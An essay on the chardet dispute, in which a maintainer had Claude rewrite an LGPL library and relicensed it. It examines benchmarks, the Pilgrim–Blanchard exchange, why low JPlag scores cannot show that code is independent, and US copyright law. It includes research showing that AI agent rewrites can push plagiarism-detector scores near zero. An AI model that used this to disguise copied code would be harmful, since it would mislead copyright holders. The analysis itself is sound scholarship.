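The new version's lead over 6.0.0 grew from 2.3 percentage points on 2,179 files to 9.9 on 2,510 and 11.4 on 3,121. When the test set first grew, by 331 files, version 6.0.0 got 153 more files right, while charset-normalizer, the detector that had replaced chardet in requests, got only 28 more. The new chardet got 353 more right, which is more than the number of files added, so something besides the test set must have changed. The most likely explanation is that Blanchard had retrained the models for 7.0.1, which fixed 24 failing tests.

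A detector's accuracy on the test files depends partly on which encodings it tries to detect. The current set includes 145 files in UTF-7, a rare encoding that charset-normalizer does not try to detect unless the file has a signature identifying it. Without these files, charset-normalizer's accuracy rises from 86.6% to 90.8%.

The scores also depend on what counts as correct. The project accepts a larger encoding that decodes the text identically, such as Windows-1252 for ISO-8859-1, which is reasonable for a program that needs to read the text. Chardet scores higher than charset-normalizer under either rule. If only exact names count, a development version of chardet from after 7.6.0 scores 82.3% and charset-normalizer 78.2%. Setting chardet to prefer exact names raises its strict score to 91.8%.

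The closest thing to an outside benchmark comes from the rival detector charset-normalizer. In March 2026 its project description, *charset normalizer* (2026), compared the speed of chardet 7.1 and charset-normalizer 3.4.6 on more than 400 files. chardet was faster on the median file, at under 1 millisecond against 1, but slower at the 95th percentile (17 milliseconds against 10) and the 99th (32 against 16). chardet's own tests later showed a similar pattern, with charset-normalizer faster on the slowest 1% of files. An edition of charset-normalizer's benchmark from before the rewrite gave chardet an accuracy of 86%, while Blanchard reports 65% for version 5.2.0. The rival's files are not an independent test, because 463 of the 472 are identical to files in chardet's own set.

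The maintainer of charset-normalizer (2026) also objected that chardet's accuracy had been measured on data it was trained on. The training and test texts did overlap before version 7.4.0, so the earlier results may be somewhat too high. But accuracy on the 3,121 files rose from 96.4% in 7.3.0 to 97.7% in 7.4.3, after the overlap was removed. Other improvements were made at the same time, so the size of the overlap's effect is unclear, but it can't account for most of the lead over 6.0.0.

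### Bugs after release

Several of the bugs came from running the tests in sequence, because later stages cannot correct a wrong answer from an early one. Stage 3 looks for UTF-7, which writes non-ASCII characters as a plus sign followed by ordinary letters and digits. Python projects often list their dependencies in a text file, sometimes with the long code that identifies an exact version in git. NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.0.1*, a copy of the release notes, reports that chardet mistook a plus sign before such a code for UTF-7. This broke tools such as tox, which runs a project's tests in several environments. Alex Rembish reported the bug and fixed it for 7.0.1, but 7.1.0 and 7.6.0 fixed further cases of ordinary text that looked like UTF-7.

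Web pages had a similar problem. Stage 5 comes before the UTF-8 check, so if a valid UTF-8 page wrongly declared its encoding as ISO-8859-1, the detector reported ISO-8859-1 and the accented letters were garbled. Version 7.5.1 gave valid UTF-8 priority over a conflicting declaration.

Other bugs had less to do with the order. Until 7.4.2, about 2% of all possible two-byte inputs crashed the library. Version 7.0.0 also changed some encoding names without documenting the change, and 7.1.0 restored the names from version 5. Despite these faults, the new detector gets far more test files right than the old one, and it has kept improving.

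### What the task itself suggests

Blanchard compares the new design with three other detectors: chardetng, Google's Compact Encoding Detector, and the one IBM wrote for ICU, a widely used library for handling international text. Henri Sivonen wrote chardetng for Firefox in Rust, without reusing code from Mozilla's old detector. All three rule out encodings or lower their rank as evidence comes in, and use statistics to choose among the rest. chardetng applies strict elimination rules before it looks at frequencies. Google's detector keeps a ranked list of probabilities and prunes it more and more aggressively. ICU scores its multi-byte encodings with lists of common characters, such as the one for Shift_JIS in Unicode's *csrmbcs.cpp*.

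ICU is the weakest of the three examples because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as the old chardet. But chardetng alone is enough to show that a programmer writing an encoding detector will probably end up eliminating impossible encodings and counting characters or bytes. These features are therefore poor evidence that 7.0.0 copied 6.0.0.

The hierarchy of probers, the state tables and the four classes of likelihood are more particular to the old library, and 7.0.0 has none of them. Blanchard chose to keep most of what remains, namely the programming interface, the encoding eras and the table of replacement names. Later work also followed Mozilla on at least one point. Old Hebrew web pages sometimes stored their letters in the order they appear on screen, from left to right, rather than in reading order. A change listed after version 7.6.0 makes chardet report text stored in screen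 order as ISO-8859-8 and text stored in reading order as Windows-1255. According to the changelog, that convention comes from Mozilla's detector.

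## What did Mark Pilgrim object to, and how did Dan Blanchard answer?

Mark Pilgrim's objection was about what the people behind the new code had already read, so a different design could not have satisfied him. He made it on 4 March 2026 by opening issue 327 on chardet's GitHub page, titled "No right to relicense this project". GitHub issues are public threads, mostly for bug reports, in which anyone with an account can comment.

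Pilgrim's post was four paragraphs long and polite. He introduced himself as chardet's original author, thanked everyone who had worked on it since and called it a free software success story. His argument, which Willison quotes at length, has four steps:

1. Anyone who modifies LGPL code and releases the result must release it under the LGPL.
2. The maintainers had "ample exposure" to chardet's LGPL code.
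3. Version 7.0.0 was therefore not a clean-room implementation, and calling it a complete rewrite made no difference.
4. Using a "fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no rights that they did not already have.

Pilgrim concluded that the new license violated the LGPL. ShiftMag quotes him as writing, "I respectfully insist that they revert the project to its original license." He did not threaten to sue or ask Blanchard to withdraw the code. Version 7.0.0 could have kept the same code under the LGPL instead of the MIT license.

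The first step of Pilgrim's argument is correct, and Blanchard never disputed it, but it applies only to modified code. The dispute is over whether 7.0.0 is a modified version of the old library. Pilgrim argued that it was because of exposure to the original code, but reading a program is not the same as modifying it. The LGPL sets conditions for people who distribute the library or a work based on it. It doesn't restrict who may write a competing library, and it doesn't mention clean rooms.

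Pilgrim's argument is stronger as a claim about proof. People who know a program well can reproduce parts of it without noticing, so without a clean room, Blanchard needed other evidence that the code was new. Pilgrim could also have strengthened the second step by discussing Claude's exposure to the old code as well as the maintainers', but the transcripts that show Claude reading old files came out later.

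### Was it really Pilgrim?

Some people who shared the news described the objector only as someone claiming to be Pilgrim. They had reason to be careful, since Pilgrim had been absent for fifteen years and the account was not the one people associated with him. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* gives the objector's username as a2mark, while chardet's old project page credits Pilgrim as @diveintomark.

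Pilgrim almost certainly wrote the post. Luka Kladaric reports in ShiftMag that the archivist and historian Jason Scott vouched for Pilgrim's identity and then stayed out of the argument, but Kladaric doesn't explain how Scott knew. Blanchard, who had more reason than anyone to question who wrote the post, answered it as Pilgrim's and has treated it that way ever since. Pilgrim's identity matters mainly because a copyright holder, unlike a bystander, can sue for infringement.

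### Blanchard's reply

Blanchard had posted a long reply by the next day. He began by conceding, as Pilgrim had said, that he had long been exposed to the original code and that the rewrite was not done in a clean room.

He then argued that these facts did not settle the matter. A clean room is meant to ensure that new code is not a derivative work of the old, so he called it "a means to an end, not the end itself" and said that measuring the code's similarity could show the same thing. He ran JPlag, a tool that looks for plagiarism in source code, and reported that 7.0.0 was at most 1.29% similar to the previous release, whereas other pairs of releases mostly scored 80% or more.

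Blanchard did not claim that using Claude gave him any extra rights, so Pilgrim's fourth step doesn't really apply to him. In his later blog post, Blanchard writes that the legal question has always been about the output, not the tool. If that is right, he could have typed the same code himself and released it under the same license.

Blanchard also mentioned the empty repository and the instruction to avoid LGPL code in his reply. The transcripts have since weakened that part of his case, so it now depends almost entirely on the contents of the new code.

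### Process or product

Pilgrim and Blanchard agree that a derivative work of chardet must stay under the LGPL and that the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation. They disagree about whether the maintainers' exposure to the old code prevents the new code from being independent. Pilgrim thinks it does, even if the rewrite is complete. Blanchard thinks independence depends on what the code contains, so the exposure doesn't matter if nothing protected from the old code remains.

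Applied strictly, Pilgrim's rule would prevent anyone who had worked on a copyleft program from writing a permissively licensed program for the same job, unless they handed the coding to outsiders. Willison recalls a comment that it would be absurd if Blanchard's volunteer work on one encoding detector barred him from writing another. The rule would also be difficult to apply to open source because, as Meeker points out, nobody can completely insulate a developer from public code.

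Someone in the GitHub thread raised an awkward consequence of Blanchard's rule that only the output matters. If a person ran leaked Windows source code through a language model and released the output as open source, Microsoft would have no complaint about that output as long as it didn't resemble the original. Kladaric calls this the sharpest observation in the debate and says the mechanism is identical to what happened with chardet.

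The Windows example is not quite the same as chardet's case, because someone with leaked Windows code has no permission to copy it, even into a model's context, while the LGPL lets anyone copy and study chardet. Blanchard was allowed to do everything he did before the release. But few people would judge the Windows case only by comparing the two programs, so the example still suggests that how a program was written should carry some weight.

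A low JPlag score can't establish independence by itself, even for someone who accepts that only the product matters. Corbet notes that a Lisp translation of chardet would have little textual similarity to the original and that most people would still call it derived. Blanchard's later post partly addresses this by comparing the designs of the two detectors as well as their text.

Some readers of Corbet's article on the Linux news site LWN thought Blanchard's purpose might matter too. smcv suggested that a court might ask whether the prompts were an obvious attempt to wash away a copyright or a good-faith attempt to make something new. dskoll thought this would go badly for Blanchard, because his only motive was, in dskoll's view, plainly to escape the LGPL. rgmoore replied that the new version was also much faster and more accurate and supported more encodings. Blanchard did have another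 motive, since he had wanted a faster design anyway. But his requirements also ruled out GPL and LGPL code, so a court that cared about purpose would find some evidence for each side.

Blanchard's framing seems closer to copyright law, which covers only a program's expression. How the program was written still matters as evidence, because a small resemblance between two programs looks more suspicious if the second programmer had the first program's source code open.

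### Should the new code have had a new name?

Blanchard had decided to keep the name chardet before Claude wrote any code. Version 7.0.0 went into the same GitHub repository as earlier versions and the same listing on PyPI, the index from which most people install Python packages. Package installers therefore treated it as an ordinary update.

Kladaric thinks Blanchard's real mistake was calling the code independent of chardet while shipping it as the next version of chardet. He considers the two incompatible, and a bigger problem than the rewrite, the use of AI or the license change taken separately. He thinks Blanchard should have published a new package, perhaps called chardetect, and announced that the 6.x series was the last under the LGPL and would get only security fixes. People could then have switched when it suited them. The package's name on PyPI would not have mattered for the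 Python standard library.

Kladaric also suggests, unflatteringly, that Blanchard didn't do this because "the value is in the name". Thousands of projects already list chardet as a dependency, and a new detector would have had to gain users from scratch. Others made the point more gently. Corbet wrote that a new module called "detectchar", with the same programming interface, would have caused far less concern. Jonathan LaCour, a fellow of the Python Software Foundation, said that with another name the whole controversy would have been "a big fat nothing-burger".

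Blanchard agrees with LaCour about that and says he considered a new name. He decided against it because chardet had so many users and he wanted "a transparent upgrade, not a fork that splits the ecosystem". Under the old name, everyone would get the faster and more accurate detector the next time they updated, and with so many downloads he thought the energy savings might be measurable. With a new name, he would have had to publish something like "chardet-next", mark the old package as deprecated, show warnings to all its users and wait. Some projects would never have switched.

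He is probably right that many users would never have switched. The requests library made charset-normalizer its default in 2021, yet five years later people were still downloading chardet in very large numbers. A better detector under an unfamiliar name could easily have attracted only a small share of those users for years.

Users who received chardet 7.0 through an automatic update also got its early bugs and a disputed license they had not chosen.

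The gains in speed and accuracy did not require a new license either. Blanchard could have released the same code as chardet 7.0.0 under the LGPL, as Pilgrim asked, and every user would have had the same improvements. But the LGPL would have kept chardet out of Python's standard library. To pursue both aims, he could have put the new detector in a separate MIT-licensed package and turned chardet into a thin LGPL wrapper that called it. Existing users would have got the faster detector automatically, and anyone who wanted to avoid the LGPL could have installed the new package directly. He would have had to maintain two packages, but both would have used the same detector.

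A new name would not have answered Pilgrim's argument, because none of its four steps depends on what the package is called. Kladaric writes that Pilgrim would have had no grounds to object to a project that didn't claim to be chardet, but a derivative work would infringe just as much if it were called "detectchar". Keeping the name also does not make independent code derivative.

Meeker treats the right to the name as a separate question of trademark, which concerns a product's origin and the quality people expect of it. By 2026, chardet's reputation was as much Blanchard's doing as anyone's, so Meeker thinks he may effectively control the name, even if using it for the rewrite was a strategic misstep. Kladaric says the name was not Blanchard's to relicense, but admits that open source has no good answer to who owns a project after its author leaves and one maintainer keeps it going for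 a decade. Keeping the name probably angered people more than it weakened Blanchard's legal position.

### The thread and its aftermath

Within about a week, Pilgrim's issue had more than 240 comments, and Kladaric judged most of them unhelpful. Some people compared Blanchard to a sex offender. Others offered to pay for lawsuits, called his work a risk to everyone who depended on it, or said he should step down and nobody should trust him again. A group called Monadic Sheep volunteered to take over the project. Someone posted a Rust rewrite of chardet just to prove a point.

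Blanchard defended his standing in the project, writing that it was "not like this was a thing I just popped into last week". Several people who disliked the license change thought he deserved better treatment. Kladaric asked where the commenters had been during the previous twelve years, while Blanchard maintained the library without funding and the two other members of the team had made no commits since 2017 at the latest. Mike Hoye wrote in the thread that developers work alone for years on software everyone needs, and then people attack them for accepting the only help that turns up, however reprehensible.

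The discussion spread to other issues on chardet's page, including one from an NVIDIA employee about the legal risk to companies. By late March, Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, had commented that as far as he knew nobody, Pilgrim included, had identified any protected expression from the old versions in 7.0.0. Pilgrim hadn't tried to do so in his post. He based his argument only on exposure to the old code, and he didn't return to the thread with anything more specific.

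Corbet predicted on 5 March that the new license would probably stand unless Pilgrim brought in lawyers, which would be expensive and might not work. That prediction has held so far. Blanchard kept publishing new versions under the old name. He also moved further from what Pilgrim wanted by replacing the MIT license with 0BSD, which imposes no conditions. He switched because of doubts about whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated code. Meeker calls the change a red herring with respect to Pilgrim's complaint.

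Pilgrim seems to have said nothing more in public, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that he has gone to court. Bradley Kuhn (posting as bkuhn) of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces copyleft licenses, announced that the Conservancy was analyzing the case and would publish the results, which would take a long time "for good reason". He advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime. The Conservancy does not appear to have published its analysis yet.

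## What does a low code-similarity score prove?

Blanchard's best-known evidence that the new code is independent is the JPlag similarity score between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, which he gave as a maximum of 1.29% in his reply to Pilgrim and 1.30% in a later post. A score that low is good evidence that Claude didn't copy the old files and change the names, but much weaker evidence that the new library is independent of the old one, because a coding agent can produce a low score even when it has access to the original code.

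### How JPlag compares programs

Universities use JPlag mainly to find students who have copied each other's programming assignments. *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) describes how it works. JPlag turns each program into a stream of tokens, each standing for a piece of syntax such as the start of a loop, an assignment or a function call. It leaves out comments, spacing, constant values and the names of variables and functions. JPlag then finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs, marks it as matched, and repeats the search among the unmarked tokens until no shared run reaches a minimum length. This minimum, which was 9 tokens in 2002 and is now 12 for Python, filters out short runs that any two programs might share.

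For example, this function counts the non-ASCII bytes in a text:

```python
def count_high(data):
    total = 0
    for byte in data:
        if byte > 127:
            total += 1
    return total
```

In a simplified set of tokens, it becomes: start function, assign, start loop, start if, assign, end if, end loop, return, end function. Someone who wanted to hide a copy might rename everything:

```python
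def tally(text):
    n = 0
    for b in text:
        if b > 127:
            n += 1
    return n
```

This produces the same nine tokens, so with a minimum run of nine the similarity is 100%. But the copier could also restructure the function:

```python
def count_high(data):
    return sum(byte > 127 for byte in data)
```

The tokens are now start function, return, call, and end function. The longest run this version shares with the original is a single token, and the similarity is 0%, even though the function has the same name and does the same job. A programmer could write either version in under a minute while looking at the original.

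JPlag reports two figures for a pair of programs:

average = 2 × matched tokens / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

maximum = matched tokens / tokens in the shorter program

JPlag's help text *Match ranking* recommends using the maximum similarity score when the programs differ greatly in size, which can happen when a plagiarist pads a copy with code that does nothing.

Prechelt and colleagues asked volunteers to disguise copied programs to see how people would try to fool JPlag, a code-similarity tool. Most spent between 7 and 40 minutes on each program. The volunteers changed names 44 times, and it never helped. Only three redesigned part of a program's structure, and each time JPlag failed to match that part. The researchers concluded that a successful disguise took a lot of work or left code that looked ridiculous to a human reader.

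Sağlam and Schmid (2025) point out in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* that people no longer have to disguise copied code themselves, because software can do it for them. In one of their tests, a simple tool inserted useless statements into copies of students' tic-tac-toe programs. The median similarity between a copy and its original fell to 5.29%, slightly below the median for programs that different students had written independently. Removing such statements before the comparison restored the figure to over 99%, but this extra step made no difference when GPT-4 had rewritten the code. Sağlam and Schmid also warn that no single threshold suits every set of programs and that a person has to make the final judgment.

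### What Blanchard's JPlag figures show

Blanchard ran JPlag on every pair of consecutive chardet releases, and on the first and last releases. He also ran Copydetect, which compares programs file by file. The table shows some of his results. Copydetect's maximum is the score of the most similar file.

| Versions | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
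| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% | 99.94% |
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

JPlag found three matches between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, totaling 47 tokens, and none of them is evidence of copying. Blanchard printed the code for all three. The longest, at 18 tokens, pairs two blocks of import statements that import different things. The second, at 15 tokens, is the standard Python code for setting up a command-line program. The third, at 14 tokens, pairs a list of language codes with a series of variables being set to false or zero.

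The 0.04% average is nearly worthless, although it sounds more impressive than the 1.30% maximum. If 47 tokens are 1.30% of the shorter program, version 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens. For the average to be 0.04%, the two versions together must have about 235,000. So even if Blanchard had taken every token of 7.0.0 from the old code, the average would have been only about 3%. Because version 1.0 is small, the average also makes 7.0.0 look far more like version 1.0 than like 6.0.0, although JPlag found only 15 matching tokens in version 1.0.

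The average similarity score alone could make chardet 6.0.0 look like a new work. It was only 3.30% between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, even though Blanchard had carried the detection code over unchanged. He describes 6.0.0 as "still a derivative, still LGPL". He attributes the low average to training infrastructure he had added, and the huge growth in generated language tables probably contributed too. The maximum stayed at 80% because most of the older, smaller program was still there.

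Even the maximum similarity score can drop sharply without a rewrite. It was 44% between 2.3.0 and 3.0.0, an ordinary release that tidied up naming conventions, added support for Turkish and returned more information about the language. JPlag ignores names, so other edits must account for most of the drop, but nobody has suggested that they freed 3.0.0 from the LGPL.

For 7.0.0, however, the maximum of 1.30% does help show whether Claude reproduced old code from memory, which the log of opened files couldn't. If Claude had written out one of the old probers, as the same model did when yannleretaille asked for one, JPlag would almost certainly have found matching runs much longer than 18 tokens, even with every name changed. This matters because Blanchard's instruction not to use the old code was a weak safeguard. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned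 Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 wrote more than 70,000 Java methods from the descriptions of copyleft ones, and asking the model not to copy had no reliable effect.

They also cite research in which models reproduced the logic of code from their training data in different words. Tools that measure overlap don't detect this. Blanchard's score therefore makes it very unlikely that Claude recalled much of the old code verbatim, but Claude could still have drawn on its memory of how the old program worked.

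### Copydetect and git blame

Copydetect uses an algorithm called winnowing, also used by MOSS, a plagiarism checker common in computer science courses. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken explain it in *Winnowing* with the line "A do run run run, a do run run". They remove the spaces and punctuation and list all 17 sequences of five letters, starting with adoru, dorun and orunr. The algorithm converts each sequence into a number, looks at four neighboring numbers at a time, and keeps the smallest in each group. The five numbers left are the text's fingerprints. If another text shares a fingerprint, it almost certainly contains the same five-letter sequence. With these settings, the algorithm detects every shared passage of at least eight letters and ignores any shorter than five.

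Copydetect's average similarity score for versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 was 3.30%. The highest score, 59%, was for a three-line file that starts the command-line program and looks much the same in any Python package. The next file, at 25%, shared encoding names and routine class definitions with a new file. Two old files scored about 10% against the new *detector.py*. In one, the matching code was mostly routine code for resetting a detector and returning its result. The other was *universaldetector.py*, the file that Claude's subagents had read in full on 27 February.

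Blanchard deliberately kept the programming interface, which accounts for part of the match with *universaldetector.py*. He acknowledges two overlaps that are more substantive: the code that counts zero bytes to recognize UTF-16 and UTF-32, and the table that pairs older encodings with newer ones. Counting zero bytes is an obvious way to recognize these encodings. The overlap in the table is less likely to be a coincidence, because Claude had extracted its entries from the old file.

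Blanchard calls JPlag's three matches "the entire overlap" between the two versions, but Copydetect found more. JPlag probably missed the table because it discards text inside quotation marks, which is nearly all the table contains. So JPlag can give a score of 1.30% even when the new code contains an apparently identical table that the model had read moments earlier. The table is small, but it shows that a low JPlag score doesn't prove nothing carried over.

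Blanchard's remaining evidence comes from git blame, which attributes all 7,188 lines of version 1.0 to Pilgrim. Pilgrim's count fell to 2,999 lines in charade 1.0.0 and 1,282 in chardet 3.0.0, and was still 1,207 in 6.0.0. In 7.0.0 it is zero. Blanchard used git's most aggressive setting for detecting lines moved or copied between files, and git still attributed all 3,931 lines to him.

Blanchard's git result is convincing evidence that he didn't move Pilgrim's lines into the new files. It establishes little else, because git records who committed a line, not where the idea came from. For example, git lists Blanchard as the author of the whole library, although Claude wrote it.

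Blanchard treats JPlag, Copydetect and git blame as three independent measures that agree. They use different methods, but a thorough rewrite lowers all three, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. A program can be closely derived from another and still share almost no text with it, as Corbet's example of a Lisp translation illustrates.

### The Luxembourg experiment

Until November 2026, nobody seems to have measured how low the score goes when an agent rewrites a whole program in the same language with the original available. Moumoula and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg then did so. They deliberately gave agents full access to the original because, if the scores still came out low, a low score couldn't rule out such access. They cite the chardet dispute as their reason for the study but take no side in it.

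They ranked copyleft Python projects of up to 15,000 lines by their popularity on GitHub and took the top six. Five use the AGPL, a version of the GPL that also covers software people use over a network, and one uses the GPL. An operator opened a copy of each project in a code editor, pasted in a fixed prompt, and wrote nothing else except "Continue" when the agent stopped early. There were three prompts, none of which mentioned licenses or hiding a copy:

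- The layout-preserving prompt asked for a line-by-line rewrite with new names and the same files.
- The paradigm prompt also asked for a different style of programming within the same modules.
- The ground-up prompt asked for a new architecture and let the agent organize the files as it liked.

The agent then ran five or six tests that compared the rewrite's output with the original's, and fixed its code until it passed them. No person edited the code.

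Fifteen of the 69 rewrites came from five models each following all three prompts on Deep-Live-Cam, a program that swaps faces in video. The models, all run through GitHub Copilot, were GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other 54 came from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models each following the ground-up prompt three times on each of the six projects. The runs took place between 17 August and 30 September 2026, when all five models were well behind the strongest available, so the results probably understate what an agent can do.

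The work was quick. In the first set, the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes and the repairs another 15. Only one rewrite passed its tests before repair, but all 15 passed afterwards. In the larger set, the medians were 30 and 20 minutes, and the agents worked for 72.5 hours in total, or about 80 minutes per rewrite. They processed 555 million tokens, the units in which language models read and write, which are different from JPlag's tokens. Moumoula and colleagues don't report how much the work cost.

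On Deep-Live-Cam, median similarity was 64% with the layout-preserving prompt, 51% with the paradigm prompt and 22% with the ground-up prompt. JPlag therefore still works reasonably well when an agent keeps a program's structure. But the pattern held for only three of the five models. Gemini scored 22% or less with every prompt, while GPT reached its highest score, 75%, with the ground-up prompt because it left some of the original files in place.

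The scores for the 54 ground-up rewrites were as follows:

| Project | Purpose | Lowest | Median | Highest | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam | Swapping faces | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% | 9 of 9 |
| algo | Setting up private networks | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% | 9 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate | Translating scientific papers | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% | 8 of 9 |
| agenticSeek | Running an AI agent locally | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 9 of 9 |
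| ChatTTS | Generating speech | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 3 of 9 |
| heretic | Removing refusals from language models | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% | 8 of 9 |

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the tests. Six scored below 5%. The 25% threshold is the study's own choice, since no accepted one exists for whole projects. Pairs of rewrites from different projects had a median similarity of 3.0% and never exceeded 10.5%. Twenty-two of the 54 rewrites scored 10.5% or less against their own originals, so by JPlag's measure they looked like unrelated programs.

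The other main result is that scores varied widely between identical runs. Claude's three rewrites of algo from the same prompt scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between identical runs accounted for 61% of the variation, the choice of project for 14%, and the choice of model for 0.1%. The rest came from particular combinations of model and project. For 7 of the 18 combinations, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25% line. Leftover files explain some of the variation, notably the 80.4% for heretic, but differences between identical runs were still the largest source when the researchers excluded that project.

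Each combination's lowest score in three attempts was 17.2% or less. A developer who wanted a low score could run the agent three times and publish only the lowest result, and readers would have no way of knowing. Nothing suggests that Blanchard did this. He describes a single rewrite, and people can check his account against the session transcripts.

### Looking for other traces

Since JPlag couldn't identify many of the rewrites, Moumoula and colleagues looked for other signs of their origin. They recorded which outside libraries each program imported and compiled a "fingerprint" of its distinctive strings, numbers, settings and function calls. Rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports and 48% of its fingerprint, while unrelated projects shared only 10% and 13%. These measures seem to be a reliable way to recognize a rewrite.

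But programs that do the same job need many of the same things. Anyone who writes a face-swapping program, for example, is likely to use the same few image libraries. One of the researchers therefore wrote a separate version of each project, working from a description of what it did and the tests. These versions contained 54% of the original's imports, the same share as the rewrites. They also contained 50% of a closely related set of fingerprint items, compared with 45% for the rewrites. Neither trace distinguished the rewrites from the separate versions better than guessing.

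This is the weakest part of the study. It had only one separate version of each project, and the researcher who wrote all six had read the originals. Blanchard had also read the original, and his independence is what people dispute. The researcher also expanded the separate versions after seeing the first results. Without that change, the rewrites of Deep-Live-Cam would have kept more of the original's fingerprint than the separate version did. The rewrites of algo kept far more than its separate version either way. Moumoula and colleagues therefore say only that they found no way to tell the two groups apart, not that none exists.

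The warning is still useful. Critics who point to something chardet 7.0.0 shares with 6.0.0 should check whether an unrelated encoding detector has it too. Blanchard's comparison with chardetng was a check of this kind.

### What the study means for chardet

Moumoula and colleagues conclude that chardet's 1.29% similarity score is equally consistent with an independent program and a rewrite made from the original. They consider a high score evidence of copying, but a low score isn't evidence either way. They recommend judging claims of copying or independence by records of how the code was produced, such as prompts, logs and the contents of the agent's workspace.

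Their conclusion is right in general but slightly too harsh on chardet. They compare Blanchard's maximum with their own scores, but each of theirs is the mean of two percentages, the matched share of each program. For chardet, those shares are 1.30% of the new version and about 0.02% of the old one, so its score on their scale is about 0.66%. None of their 69 rewrites scored that low, and neither did a typical pair of unrelated rewrites. If Blanchard had simply given Claude the old code and asked for a new architecture, a score of 0.66% would have been surprising.

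The comparison isn't exact, because the projects differ. Five of the six are applications built on machine-learning libraries, and much of their code calls those libraries. Two programs that make the same calls will probably match in places even if people wrote them independently. The study lists chardet as an example of a project whose value lies in its own algorithms, and includes a caveat that its results may not apply to such projects. chardet's score may be lower partly for that reason, and a stronger model might also get lower scores than those in the study.

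The processes also differed. The agents in the study edited the original files in place and could consult all of them throughout, whereas Claude started from an empty repository and read only a few old files. Blanchard reviewed Claude's code, but nobody reviewed the study's rewrites. The tests used in the study ran only 20% to 58% of the original code's lines. Moumoula and colleagues didn't test agents that worked from a description alone, so they can't say what score a process like Blanchard's would normally produce.

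### When the agent can't see the source

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same month, comes closer to Blanchard's process. It started from 282 real projects. For each one, an agent wrote tests and a description of what every module did. The source code was then hidden, and the agent rebuilt the project from the descriptions with a different arrangement of modules. The researchers kept only rewrites that passed the tests. Most came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than those in the Luxembourg study.

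The next test was whether software could tell a rewrite's true source from an independent project of the same kind. Each detector's result is the chance that it gives the true pair the higher score, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The best detector that could handle the whole benchmark, a neural network trained on code, reached 0.66. JPlag itself was not tested. Two other tools that compare tokens scored 0.50 and 0.54, though they could process only some of the projects.

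The neural network did somewhat better at picking the source from a list of 20 candidates, ranking it first 22% of the time. But in only 1% of cases, the rewrite was also more similar to its source than independent projects of the same kind were. Hu and colleagues conclude that finding the most similar program is much easier than showing that one program came from another, and warn that low scores "do not establish independent authorship".

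Hu and colleagues' benchmark labels all these rewrites as derived from their sources, because the descriptions used to write them came from the source code. But describing a program and then rebuilding it without seeing the code is close to what companies do in a clean room to avoid making a derivative work. Hu and colleagues say their labels record where the code came from and are not legal findings.

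## Is the rewrite bound by the original license under copyright law?

If Pilgrim sued, the outcome would depend on whether version 7.0.0 contains protected expression from the old library. On the evidence so far, it contains very little, and most of that is Blanchard's own work. The LGPL therefore probably does not bind the new version in the United States. The answer is a little less clear in Europe, and no court is known to have ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite like this one.

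### Why the license depends on copyright

Debian's packagers list the old code under version 2.1 of the LGPL or any later version. Version 2.1 requires the same license for any "work based on the Library", which means the library itself or any derivative work under copyright law. This includes a copy "translated straightforwardly into another language". Distributing such a work without following the license infringes copyright, because nothing else gives permission to do so. Distributing a program that isn't based on the library doesn't require that permission, so the license's conditions don't apply.

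Michael Weinberg, in a post on what open-source hardware can teach software developers, argues that open source has always relied on the assumption that people who want to reuse a program must copy its code, which requires a license. AI makes it easier to reproduce a program's behavior without copying its code. Weinberg would not want courts to respond by expanding copyright, because whoever first wrote a routine for sorting numbers could then control everyone else's sorting routines for life plus 70 years.

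A license can also be a contract, and contracts can restrict things that copyright does not. According to Judge Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), programmers who sued over GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, still have two breach-of-contract claims. But a contract claim would not help Pilgrim much, because the LGPL's conditions cover only works based on the library. Even if the LGPL binds Blanchard as a contract, a court would still have to decide whether 7.0.0 is such a work.

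### Access and similarity

To win an infringement case in the United States, a copyright owner must prove that the defendant copied protected expression. Witnesses to copying are rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the original and from similarities that are unlikely to be coincidental. The works must also be substantially similar after the court sets aside everything that copyright doesn't cover.

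Blanchard has conceded that he had access to the old code, and copying does not have to be deliberate to infringe. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" by unconsciously using its melody in "My Sweet Lord". Pilgrim was therefore right to think that exposure matters. But in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, abandoned its rule that an owner with strong proof of access needs less proof of similarity. So Blanchard's twelve years with the old code cannot make up for a lack of similarity in the new code.

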